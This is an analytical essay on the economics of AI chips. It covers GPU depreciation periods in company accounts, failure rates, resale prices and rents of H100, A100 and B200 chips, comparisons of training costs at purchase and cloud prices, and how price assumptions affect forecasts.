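In company accounts, depreciation spreads an asset's cost over the years the company expects to use it. An H100 that costs $40,000, including its share of the server, adds $6,667 a year to expenses over six years. Under this "straight-line" method, the charge stays the same even if the chip's market price halves or doubles.

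AI chips rarely fail physically. Zeoli cites replacement records from Delta, a cluster at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, which imply that its operators replaced 0.36% of A100s and 0.82% of H100s a year. Those rates are based on only six replacements, two of them H100s. At 0.82% a year, about 5% of H100s would fail in six years.

People also cite a failure rate of 9% a year, which comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. Faulty GPUs or their memory interrupted that training 220 times in 54 days. Zeoli explains that these were interruptions of the job, and that most memory errors need only a software repair and a restart. Similarly, Cao and colleagues logged 58 incidents in a year with the used V100s and solved 50 of them with resets. They report a hardware failure rate of 6.25%, but that also includes processors and network cards. Only one of the 128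 GPUs failed, or 0.8%.

Economic depreciation, the loss of an asset's market value, is the kind of depreciation that belongs in the user-cost formula. Zhang and colleagues trace the standard method to Charles Hulten and Frank Wykoff, who showed in 1981 that economists should infer economic depreciation from the prices of used assets. It includes both wear and obsolescence. The resale prices of the 40 GB A100 imply depreciation of 27% a year, nearly all of which must be obsolescence because so few chips fail.

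Zeoli's estimate from the A100's rent is lower, at 18% a year. It makes sense that resale prices fall faster than rent, because running costs don't fall with the rent. The rent fell by 17% a year, from $4.10 an hour in 2020 to about $1.30 in 2026, but the income left after running costs of $0.40 an hour fell by 21% a year. An older chip also has fewer years of income ahead of it, which lowers its resale price further.

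The 18% figure is weak because it compares Amazon's launch rate of $4.10 with a 2026 range for the wider market, where many sellers charge much less than Amazon. If the 33% cut in June 2025 was the only change Amazon made to its on-demand rate, that rate fell by just 6% to 7% a year.

### Depreciation periods in company accounts

The large buyers of AI chips all depreciate most of their servers over periods of up to five or six years. The table shows the yearly depreciation expense on $40,000 of equipment for each period, assuming no resale value at the end.

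| Company | Period for servers | Yearly expense on $40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 5 to 6 years | $6,667–8,000 |
| Alphabet | up to 6 years | $6,667 or more |
| Microsoft | 2 to 6 years | $6,667–20,000 |
| Meta | 5.5 years for most | $7,273 |
| CoreWeave | 6 years (at its 2025 stock market listing) | $6,667 |

Cooper (2026) reports in *Hyperscaler depreciation* that most of the large companies lengthened their depreciation periods more than once, starting from three or four years. At the start of 2025, Amazon cut the period for some of its equipment from six years to five, citing faster technical progress, especially in AI. In the same reporting season, Meta extended its period to five and a half years.

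Microsoft's range of useful lives is too wide to show how it depreciates AI chips. Hudson Labs' *Microsoft Extended Server Useful Life From 4 to 6 Years* quotes the company's accounts for the year to June 2026 and dates the last change for servers to July 2022. According to CFO Dive, Microsoft's July 2026 change from 15 years to 25 applies to data-centre and office buildings.

### Burry's charge and the replies

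Michael Burry, the investor portrayed in *The Big Short*, argued in late 2025 that these periods are too long and called the practice "one of the more common frauds" of recent times. He estimated that the industry would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast* (Duprey, 2026) summarises his argument that chips have a shorter economic life than the accounts assume because Nvidia releases a new generation every 12 to 18 months.

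Burry's estimate of $176 billion is plausible if chips last only three years, so the dispute is about how long they last. Cutting the depreciation period from six years to three raises the yearly expense by a sixth of the purchase price. His estimate is about $59 billion a year, which corresponds to roughly $350 billion of equipment. Zeoli reports that the four largest buyers planned about $670 billion of capital spending for 2026 alone, though that includes buildings.

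The companies mostly reply that old chips are still heavily used. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in August 2026 that its chips were "fully utilized across every cloud we serve". In November, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. Zeoli adds that Alphabet's head of infrastructure has said seven- and eight-year-old TPUs are fully utilized. Zeoli also says that cloud companies retired earlier Nvidia chips after seven to nine years, when the chips still worked.

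These replies address the weaker version of the criticism. Duprey notes that Burry's argument is consistent with old chips keeping some commercial value. An eight-year-old chip can be fully booked and still earn a small fraction of what it earned when new.

Cooper gives a better defence of the accounts. A useful life depends on how long a company plans to keep its equipment, so two companies can honestly choose different periods for the same chip. A company that plans to sell after three years also subtracts the expected resale price before it spreads the cost over those years. If a period proves too long, the company must eventually report a loss. Amazon recorded about $920 million of extra charges on equipment it retired early. The threat of such a charge gives managers a reason to choose a realistic period, but the reason is weak if they expect to leave before the charge is recorded.

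Resale prices allow a rough test of depreciation schedules. A $30,000 H100 depreciated over six years has a book value of $15,000 after three. Cao and colleagues put the price of a used H100 at $18,500 in March 2026, about three years after the first large purchases, so the six-year schedule was slightly too fast for early buyers.

The same test is inconclusive for the V100. Its book value after three years would have been $5,000. Its market value at that age would be about $6,100 according to the fitted curve, but about $1,400 assuming a constant yearly loss. Prices from those years would settle the question, but the data don't include them.

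A chip's resale price can fall below its book value without the company recording a loss. Rajgopal explains that under US rules a company writes equipment down only if the cash it expects from the equipment, without discounting, is less than the book value. For example, a company would record no loss on a chip with a book value of $15,000 and a resale price of $10,000 if it expected the chip to bring in $16,000 over its remaining years.

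### The timing of the expense

Even if six years is the right depreciation period, charging the same amount each year may be wrong. Zeoli gives the example of an H100 bought in late 2023 for $40,000 and rented out 70% of the time at short-term market rates. After running costs, it earns $32,500 in the first year, $17,800 in the second and $14,700 in the third, and then about $12,000 a year, assuming a rent of $2.35 an hour. The straight-line charge of $6,667 a year is 21% of the income in year one and 56% in year six, so the chip looks most profitable at the start.

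Zeoli's alternative is sum-of-years-digits, a standard method that charges 6/21 of the cost in the first year, 5/21 in the second and so on down to 1/21 in the sixth. Depreciation is then $11,400 in year one and $1,900 in year six, which follows the pattern of income much more closely.

The strength of that pattern depends on the type of rental. The owner could instead have signed a new one-year contract each autumn at the midpoints of SemiAnalysis' survey ($2.98, $2.00 and $1.70), with the customer paying for every hour. After the same running costs, the chip would have earned about $22,600, $14,000 and $11,400. The income still halves by the third year, but the owner takes 2.3 years to recover the $40,000 instead of 1.4.

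The timing matters because the companies are growing fast. When a company adds chips every year, most of its chips are young, and straight-line depreciation charges too little of a chip's cost in its early years. In Zeoli's model, it takes 40% of net income from the chips if their number is constant, but only 31% if their number grows by 50% a year. Reported margins would therefore shrink when growth slows, even if every chip lasted six years. This criticism is more convincing than Burry's because it doesn't depend on the chips having a short life.

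Cooper finds a related problem in US accounting rules, which, unlike international ones, don't require companies to depreciate the major parts of an asset separately. Suppose a $300,000 server contains $200,000 of GPUs that last four years and $100,000 of other parts that last eight. Depreciating them separately would give an expense of $62,500 a year for the first four years, compared with $50,000 a year if the whole server were depreciated over six.

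### What the 2026 rents settle

The rise in rents during 2026 is strong evidence that H100s will stay useful for longer than three years. From the March contract price of $2.35 an hour, rents could fall by about 45% a year for three years before dropping below Zeoli's running costs of $0.40 an hour. A chip from 2023 would then be six years old. A company short of electricity might still replace it sooner, because a newer chip could earn more from the same power.

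Contracts for older chips support the same conclusion. In August 2026, CoreWeave signed a contract for A100s that runs to 2029, nine years after the chip's launch. But depreciation starts when a company puts a chip into service, so for A100s that CoreWeave began using in 2023, the contract shows a life of about six years rather than nine.

Rents are much weaker evidence about the value of chips over a full cycle. H100 rents rose mainly because customers could not get newer chips, and 정 reports that even the trading platform Ornn described this as the opposite of normal depreciation. Duprey expects that Vera Rubin systems could ease the shortage and weaken demand for older chips. If that happens, H100 owners could lose several years' worth of value in a few months while still recording equal depreciation each year in their accounts.

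Market rents are also weak evidence of what chips are worth to companies that don't rent them out. Rajgopal gives the example of Meta, where a chip that ranks advertisements may be worth far more to the company than to any buyer, or may be a poor investment despite a good resale price. A sensible depreciation period doesn't show that the chip earns more than the cost of the capital used to buy it.

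A quick payback would make it less important whether a chip lasts six years. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* puts the cost of a 72-GPU rack at about $4.5 million, including the building, power and cooling. At quoted rents of $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year, it estimates that the rack would pay for itself in around one year at full use. However, the paper warns that frequent replacement would leave investors with less cash even if each chip paid for itself.

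## Studies that cost the same computing both ways

A researcher can estimate the cost of training an AI model from the purchase price of the chips or from the rent for the same hours of use. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) does both and is still the main direct comparison. Its data end in 2023, before Blackwell chips arrived and before the shortage of 2026.

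From a database of 796 notable models, Cottier and colleagues selected the 276 that were published between October 2015 and December 2023 and had an estimate of training compute. They kept the 41 that were among the ten most compute-intensive models at release. They also collected 52 purchase prices and 90 rental prices for 24 types of chip.

### Two costs for one training run

The hardware method starts from the earliest known price of the chip. It adds the rest of the server and about 23% for the network between servers, then assumes that the equipment loses value at the rate at which better chips arrive. That rate is 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or 28%. The cost of using a chip for an hour is

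start value = purchase cost / 10^(0.14 × years since purchase)

cost per chip-hour = start value × 0.322 / 8,760,

where 0.322 is 0.14 × ln 10, the yearly rate of loss, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year.

For example, an A100 cost about $25,000 as part of an eight-chip server in 2020, or $30,700 with its share of the network. A year later it would be worth $22,200, and an hour of training would use up $0.82 of that value, not including the cost of electricity.

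The cloud method multiplies the same chip-hours by a rental price. Cottier and colleagues normally used the price for a three-year commitment, even for shorter training runs, because quotes they had requested suggested this was closest to what AI developers pay after negotiating. When they had no price for the right chip, provider and date, they used the closest available match.

| Method | Models | Yearly growth in training cost | 90% confidence interval |
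|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase prices and energy | 41 | 2.4-fold | 2.0 to 2.9 |
| Purchase prices and energy, without Google's TPUs | 22 | 3.0-fold | 2.4 to 3.7 |
| Cloud rents | 36 | 2.5-fold | 2.1 to 3.1 |

The growth rates are close, but the cloud costs are about twice as high on average. Cottier and colleagues expected the cloud costs to be higher because most developers of the largest models own their chips or have private rental deals.

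The user-cost formula explains a good part of the gap. The hardware method leaves out interest, and it charges a training run only for the hours it uses, which leaves out the cost of idle time. Adding 10% interest and assuming the chips are busy 80% of the time would raise the hardware part of the cost by 64%. Buildings, maintenance and the provider's profit could easily account for the rest.

Cottier and colleagues could check their estimated cost levels against only two models. For BLOOM, an open model from 2022, they estimated $0.8 million to $0.9 million from hardware costs and $2 million from cloud rents. The final training run used 37% of the project's energy, and the same share of its €3 million grant would be about $1.2 million, which is closer to the hardware estimate. For Meta's OPT-175B, the developers' logbook implies a cost of $1.98 million. The cloud estimate of $1.5 million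 is closer to that figure, and the hardware estimate of $0.7 million is far too low.

Two models are too few to show which method estimates the level of costs more accurately, particularly as the BLOOM figure is itself an estimate. BLOOM's developers put the whole project at $2 million to $5 million of cloud computing, and 37% of that is $0.7 million to $1.9 million.

### How the study priced Google's chips

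Almost half of the 41 hardware estimates involve TPUs, which Google didn't sell, so Cottier and colleagues made a low and a high estimate for each version. For the low one, they scaled the manufacturing cost of an H100 by the TPU's relative speed and adjusted for the TPU's date. For the high one, they did the same with the market price of a similar GPU from around the same time. For the TPU v4, this gave $2,203 and $12,119. They used the geometric mean, about $5,200, and the results for the other versions were also a little over $5,000.

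The high estimate for the TPU v4 is 5.5 times the low one, so the purchase figures for TPUs are uncertain. The rental figures are more reliable because Google Cloud published rental prices for some TPUs.

Removing the TPU-trained models raises the growth rate from 2.4-fold to 3.0-fold a year, a much larger change than switching from purchase prices to rents. This may be partly because Google's models differ from the others in size and timing. Cottier and colleagues don't report the cloud growth rate without TPUs, which would help show how much of the change those differences explain.

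### Why similar growth rates prove little about prices

Training costs rose mainly because developers used far more computing. The growth in cost is

growth in chip-hours × growth in cost per chip-hour,

and both methods use the same chip-hours. Similar results are therefore likely even if rents and purchase prices follow somewhat different trends.

Dividing 2.5 by 2.4 suggests that rents rose about 4% a year relative to the hardware cost of a chip-hour, although the two samples aren't identical. The difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.13). But a calculation from the rounded results suggests that the data would also fit a gap of roughly 10% a year, which would double the ratio of rents to hardware costs over eight years. The study is good evidence that either method can measure the growth of training budgets, but much weaker evidence that rents and purchase prices fall at the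 same rate.

The methods also depend partly on a price trend. The 0.14 comes from Epoch AI's earlier estimate of how fast performance per dollar improved, measured with 32-bit numbers and mostly at purchase prices. It is used to calculate the value of a chip when training starts, the value lost during training, and the date adjustment for TPUs. Using the hardware results to confirm that purchase-price trend would therefore be partly circular.

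The assumed depreciation rate affects the estimated costs more than their growth. Lowering the rate to 0.10 cut the costs by 15% on average, and raising it to 0.18 increased them by 10%. Neither change significantly affected the growth rate. The effect on costs is small because, with faster depreciation, the hardware is worth less when training starts but loses a larger share of that value each hour.

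### What spending data since 2023 add

Epoch AI's newer estimate of 49% a year, or 0.17 orders of magnitude, is within the range that Cottier and colleagues tested. Using it would raise their cost estimates by less than 10%.

The spending figures behind that estimate also show where the growth in computing came from. The table adds up Epoch AI's quarterly figures, in 2025 dollars.

| Year | Spending on AI chips | Growth in spending | Growth in performance per dollar | Growth in computing bought |
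|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $39 billion | – | – | – |
| 2024 | $120 billion | 3.1-fold | 1.2-fold | 3.8-fold |
| 2025 | $196 billion | 1.6-fold | 1.9-fold | 3.1-fold |

Companies got more computing in 2024 mostly by spending more, but in 2025 better chips contributed more than extra spending did. An error in the price trend therefore matters more for recent years than for the period Cottier and colleagues studied. These data cover only purchases, and nobody seems to have published a matching series that values the same chips at the rental prices of the time.

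### Launch prices and rents of 90 cloud servers

*When we pay for AI cloud compute, what are we really paying for?* (2025), published on the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, compares the hourly prices of 90 types of GPU server with the GPUs' launch prices and maximum power use. The servers are from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and two French providers, Scaleway and OVH. Hourly prices were closely correlated with launch prices (0.9) and less so with power use (0.68).

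The article's conclusion gives the opposite order, with power use slightly more closely correlated with the rent. That must be a mistake if the reported coefficients are right. *Cloud Compute, Energy and Cost*, the project's interactive data tool, calls both correlations strong without ranking them.

Electricity is too cheap to explain much of the rent. The article estimates that a server with one V100 uses $423 of electricity a year in Virginia, or about $0.05 an hour, while the V100 rents for $2 to $3 an hour. Power use and rent probably rise together mainly because faster chips need more power and cost more to buy.

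The correlation of 0.9 is partly due to server size. A server with eight GPUs has eight times the hardware of one with a single GPU of the same type, and costs roughly eight times as much to rent. A sample that mixes sizes would therefore show a strong correlation even if providers priced different chips quite inconsistently.

The correlation also doesn't measure trends, because it compares chips at a single date. If every rent halved while purchase prices stayed the same, the correlation would not change.

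| | Purchase price | Rent in year 1 | Rent in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip A | $10,000 | $1.00 | $0.50 |
| Chip B | $20,000 | $2.00 | $1.00 |
| Chip C | $40,000 | $4.00 | $2.00 |

The correlation between purchase prices and rents is 1 in both years, but purchase prices don't reflect the 50% fall in rents.

The high correlation could be misleading, because it probably arises partly from large cloud companies leaving the posted rents of old chips unchanged. The V100's posted rent of $2 to $3 an hour still fits its launch price of about $10,000, but Cao and colleagues bought used V100s for $170 in 2024. In October 2025, when the article came out, a one-year contract for the much faster H100 cost about $1.70 an hour.

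### The saving from switching to a newer chip

Recent prices also allow a comparison between generations of chips. On 7 September 2026, 정 reports, Ornn's index put the H100 at $3.28 an hour and the B200 at $6.75, or 2.06 times as much. The B200 is probably 2.3 to 2.5 times as fast as the H100. The lower figure is for the B300 at 8 bits, and the higher one, implied by Epoch AI's prices and performance figures, is for the GB200, a close relative of the B200. If the B200's speed is in this range, switching to it from the H100 made rented computing 11% to 18% cheaper.

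The saving looks much larger at purchase prices. In Epoch AI's data for the last quarter of 2025, the GB200 offered 1.76 times as much performance per dollar as the H100, so the same computing cost 43% less.

The comparison mixes dates and products. The savings at purchase and rental prices differ because the GB200 cost about 1.43 times as much as a new H100 to buy, while the B200 cost 2.06 times as much to rent. A different measure of speed can't close the gap, because it would change both savings. With a speed advantage of 2.3 instead of 2.5, the saving at purchase prices would also fall, from 43% to 38%.

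The next table tests some explanations, assuming a speed advantage of 2.5 throughout. The row on running costs uses the earlier assumptions of 10% interest, a 30% yearly loss of value and 80% use, and assumes that running costs rise from $0.50 to $1.00 an hour.

| Prices compared | Newer chip's price relative to the H100 | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| New GB200 and new H100 modules | 1.43 | 43% |
| The same modules, with running costs | 1.57 | 37% |
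| New B300 and new H100 servers | 1.68 | 33% |
| New GB200 module and used H100 | 2.01 | 20% |
| New B300 server and refurbished H100 server | 2.21 | 12% |
| B200 and H100 rents on Ornn's index | 2.06 | 18% |

Running costs and the rest of the server each explain part of the gap. Using second-hand H100 prices closes nearly all of it, whether they come from Cao and colleagues ($18,500) or from Hashrate Index's asking prices for refurbished servers.

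This makes sense because new H100s made up only about 1% of spending by the end of 2025, so the 43% saving is relative to a price that few buyers were paying. Many customers still rented H100s, though, at rents that had to compete with those of newer chips.

When customers can get either chip, this competition should leave only a small saving from choosing the newer one, even if computing is getting cheaper quickly. That progress shows up as a falling H100 rent over time. Comparing the two chips' rents on the same day mostly shows whether the H100's rent has already adjusted.

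Customers also pay for memory. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100 but has more memory, and it rented for $4.56 on Ornn's index, 39% more than the H100. Rented computing was 36% to 41% cheaper on the B200 than on the H200. If the extra memory added $4,000 to the H200's purchase price, as Epoch AI estimates, computing at purchase prices would be about 50% cheaper on the GB200 than on the H200. The gap between the rental and purchase savings is much smaller here than in the comparison with the H100, so some of that larger gap probably comes from comparing a newer chip with one that has much less memory.

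The date of the rental prices matters at least as much. In April 2026, the SemiAnalysis composite put the B200's rent at only 1.3 times the H100's. That implies computing cost 43% to 48% less on the B200 than on the H100, in line with the saving implied by purchase prices. On 28 November, EconoTimes reported implied rents of $9.52 for the B200 and $2.95 for the H100, a ratio of 3.2. At that ratio, computing cost 29% to 40% more on the B200.

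These figures come from different indexes, so differences in method may explain some of the change. But Silicon Data's figures moved in the same direction. According to 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, short-term B200 rents rose 28% between May and November 2026, much more than H100 and A100 rents. Prices rose 22% for 12-month contracts and 14% for 24-month contracts.

Prices rose less on longer contracts, which suggests that customers and providers expected the shortage to ease. If a 24-month price is roughly the average of two yearly prices, the price for the second year rose only about 6%. Scarcity is therefore a likely reason the B200's relative rent rose during 2026, so a saving calculated from one month's rents is a poor basis for a long-term trend.

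### The effect on forecasts

If the computing a dollar buys grows 49% a year, a dollar will buy 7.3 times as much after five years, compared with 3.7 times as much at 30% a year. A computing cluster that costs $10 billion today would then cost $1.4 billion at the faster rate and $2.7 billion at the slower one.

With a fixed budget, a forecaster who assumes that computing per dollar grows 30% a year instead of 49% would expect to reach the five-year level of computing 2.6 years later. The delay is much shorter if spending also grows. If spending grows 2.4-fold a year, as in Cottier and colleagues' study, computing increases 585-fold in five years with the faster price trend and in 5.6 years with the slower one. The choice of price series therefore matters most for forecasts in which investment slows.

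The starting cost can affect a projection as much as the growth rate. Cottier and colleagues started from GPT-4's $40 million in hardware and energy and projected that the most expensive announced training run would cost $1 billion by the start of 2027. If GPT-4 cost twice as much at cloud prices, and costs grew 2.5-fold a year, the projected cost would pass $1 billion around the end of 2025. The study also cites a 2024 remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on one run that year, earlier than either projection.

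Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, bases its forecasts on a purchase price. In the main text, an H100 costs $30,000 and performs about 10^15 operations a second, which comes to 3 × 10^22 operations over a year, or about 10^18 per dollar of hardware. The appendix uses $40,000 and rounds to the same 10^18, so the two prices produce identical forecasts.

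Rents can't directly replace this figure. Renting an H100 continuously for a year at the March 2026 contract price of $2.35 an hour costs about $20,600, or 69% of the $30,000 purchase price, but a buyer still owns the chip afterwards. Converting between rental and purchase prices requires the user-cost formula.

*GATE* assumes by default that hardware performance per dollar initially grows at a continuous rate of 27.5% a year, which compounds to 32% a year, the same as Epoch AI's long-run figure. If that rate stayed constant, a dollar would buy four times as much computing after five years. But *GATE* also assumes that improvements get harder to find and that chips approach a physical limit. If research spending stayed flat, the continuous rate would fall to about 22% by the time performance per dollar had quadrupled. Keeping it at 27.5% would take about five times the original research budget.

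Other assumptions in the model can matter more than the choice of price. *GATE* makes computing more expensive when the economy adds it quickly. With the default settings, adding new capacity equal to a quarter of the existing stock in a year costs twice what the hardware price alone implies. The effect is similar to that of a shortage, but the model has no rental market, so scarcity cannot raise the rent of older chips.

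*GATE* also removes 30% of the computing stock each year. This is a loss of computing power, whereas the 28% in Cottier and colleagues' study is a loss in the value of chips that keep working. The 30% comes from GPU failures in Titan, a US supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. Recent replacement rates for A100s and H100s are below 1% a year. At 30%, 41% of the original capacity is left after three years, compared with about 97% at 1%. Companies may also retire working chips to free up electricity, but the Titan data don't measure that.

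### Matching the price to the question

A company building a data centre needs current quotes for complete systems, including delivery dates and any clause that lets the seller raise the price. Chip prices alone are not enough, because in Cottier and colleagues' breakdown, chips made up only 44% of the hardware and energy cost on average, while the rest of the server made up 29%, networking 17% and energy 9%. If only the chips became 20% cheaper, the total would fall by about 9%. The company also needs contract rental prices and resale prices to judge whether the investment will pay off.

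A buyer also has to raise the full purchase price at the start. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire, 20 times the cost they assign to the final training run.

Purchase prices are nearly irrelevant to a start-up that rents for a month. Renting eight H100s for 730 hours would have cost about $16,000 at the transaction price that EconoTimes reported for mid-October 2026, $20,600 at the median advertised rate, and $40,200 at Amazon's on-demand rate. The start-up can use the transaction index to judge an offer, but it can learn what it will pay only from a quote for available chips.

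The start-up should also test its own software before choosing a chip. In early September, the B200 was cheaper only for work that ran more than 2.06 times as fast on it, and at EconoTimes' late-November prices the threshold was 3.2 times. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, which studies AI models that anyone can download and run, similarly finds that the cost ranking of Nvidia's chips reverses when users run the models themselves on rented hardware.

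The right price to use in forecasting training budgets depends on how the developer gets its chips. Purchase prices plus interest and running costs suit a company that owns its data centres, and multi-year contract prices suit one that rents, but on-demand rates suit neither. The starting cost and the trend should come from the same kind of price wherever possible, because applying a hardware price trend to a cloud rent assumes that the gap between rents and hardware prices stays constant.

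A forecast of hardware prices, however accurate, covers only part of the cost of developing a model. For the four models that Cottier and colleagues studied in most detail, including GPT-4, hardware made up 47% to 64% of development costs, so halving its price would have cut the total by about a quarter to a third. Staff accounted for another 29% to 49%. Experiments and failed attempts brought total computing to between 1.2 and 4 times the amount used in the final training run.

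A statistician measuring investment needs purchase prices adjusted for quality and weighted by sales. To measure the price of cloud services, the statistician needs the rents that customers actually pay, including those on old contracts, because an index of new contracts alone would exaggerate sudden changes. The statistician also needs to keep GPU rental separate from the sale of AI output, because a combined index could stay flat when GPU rents and token prices move in opposite directions, as Phillips found they did in 2026.
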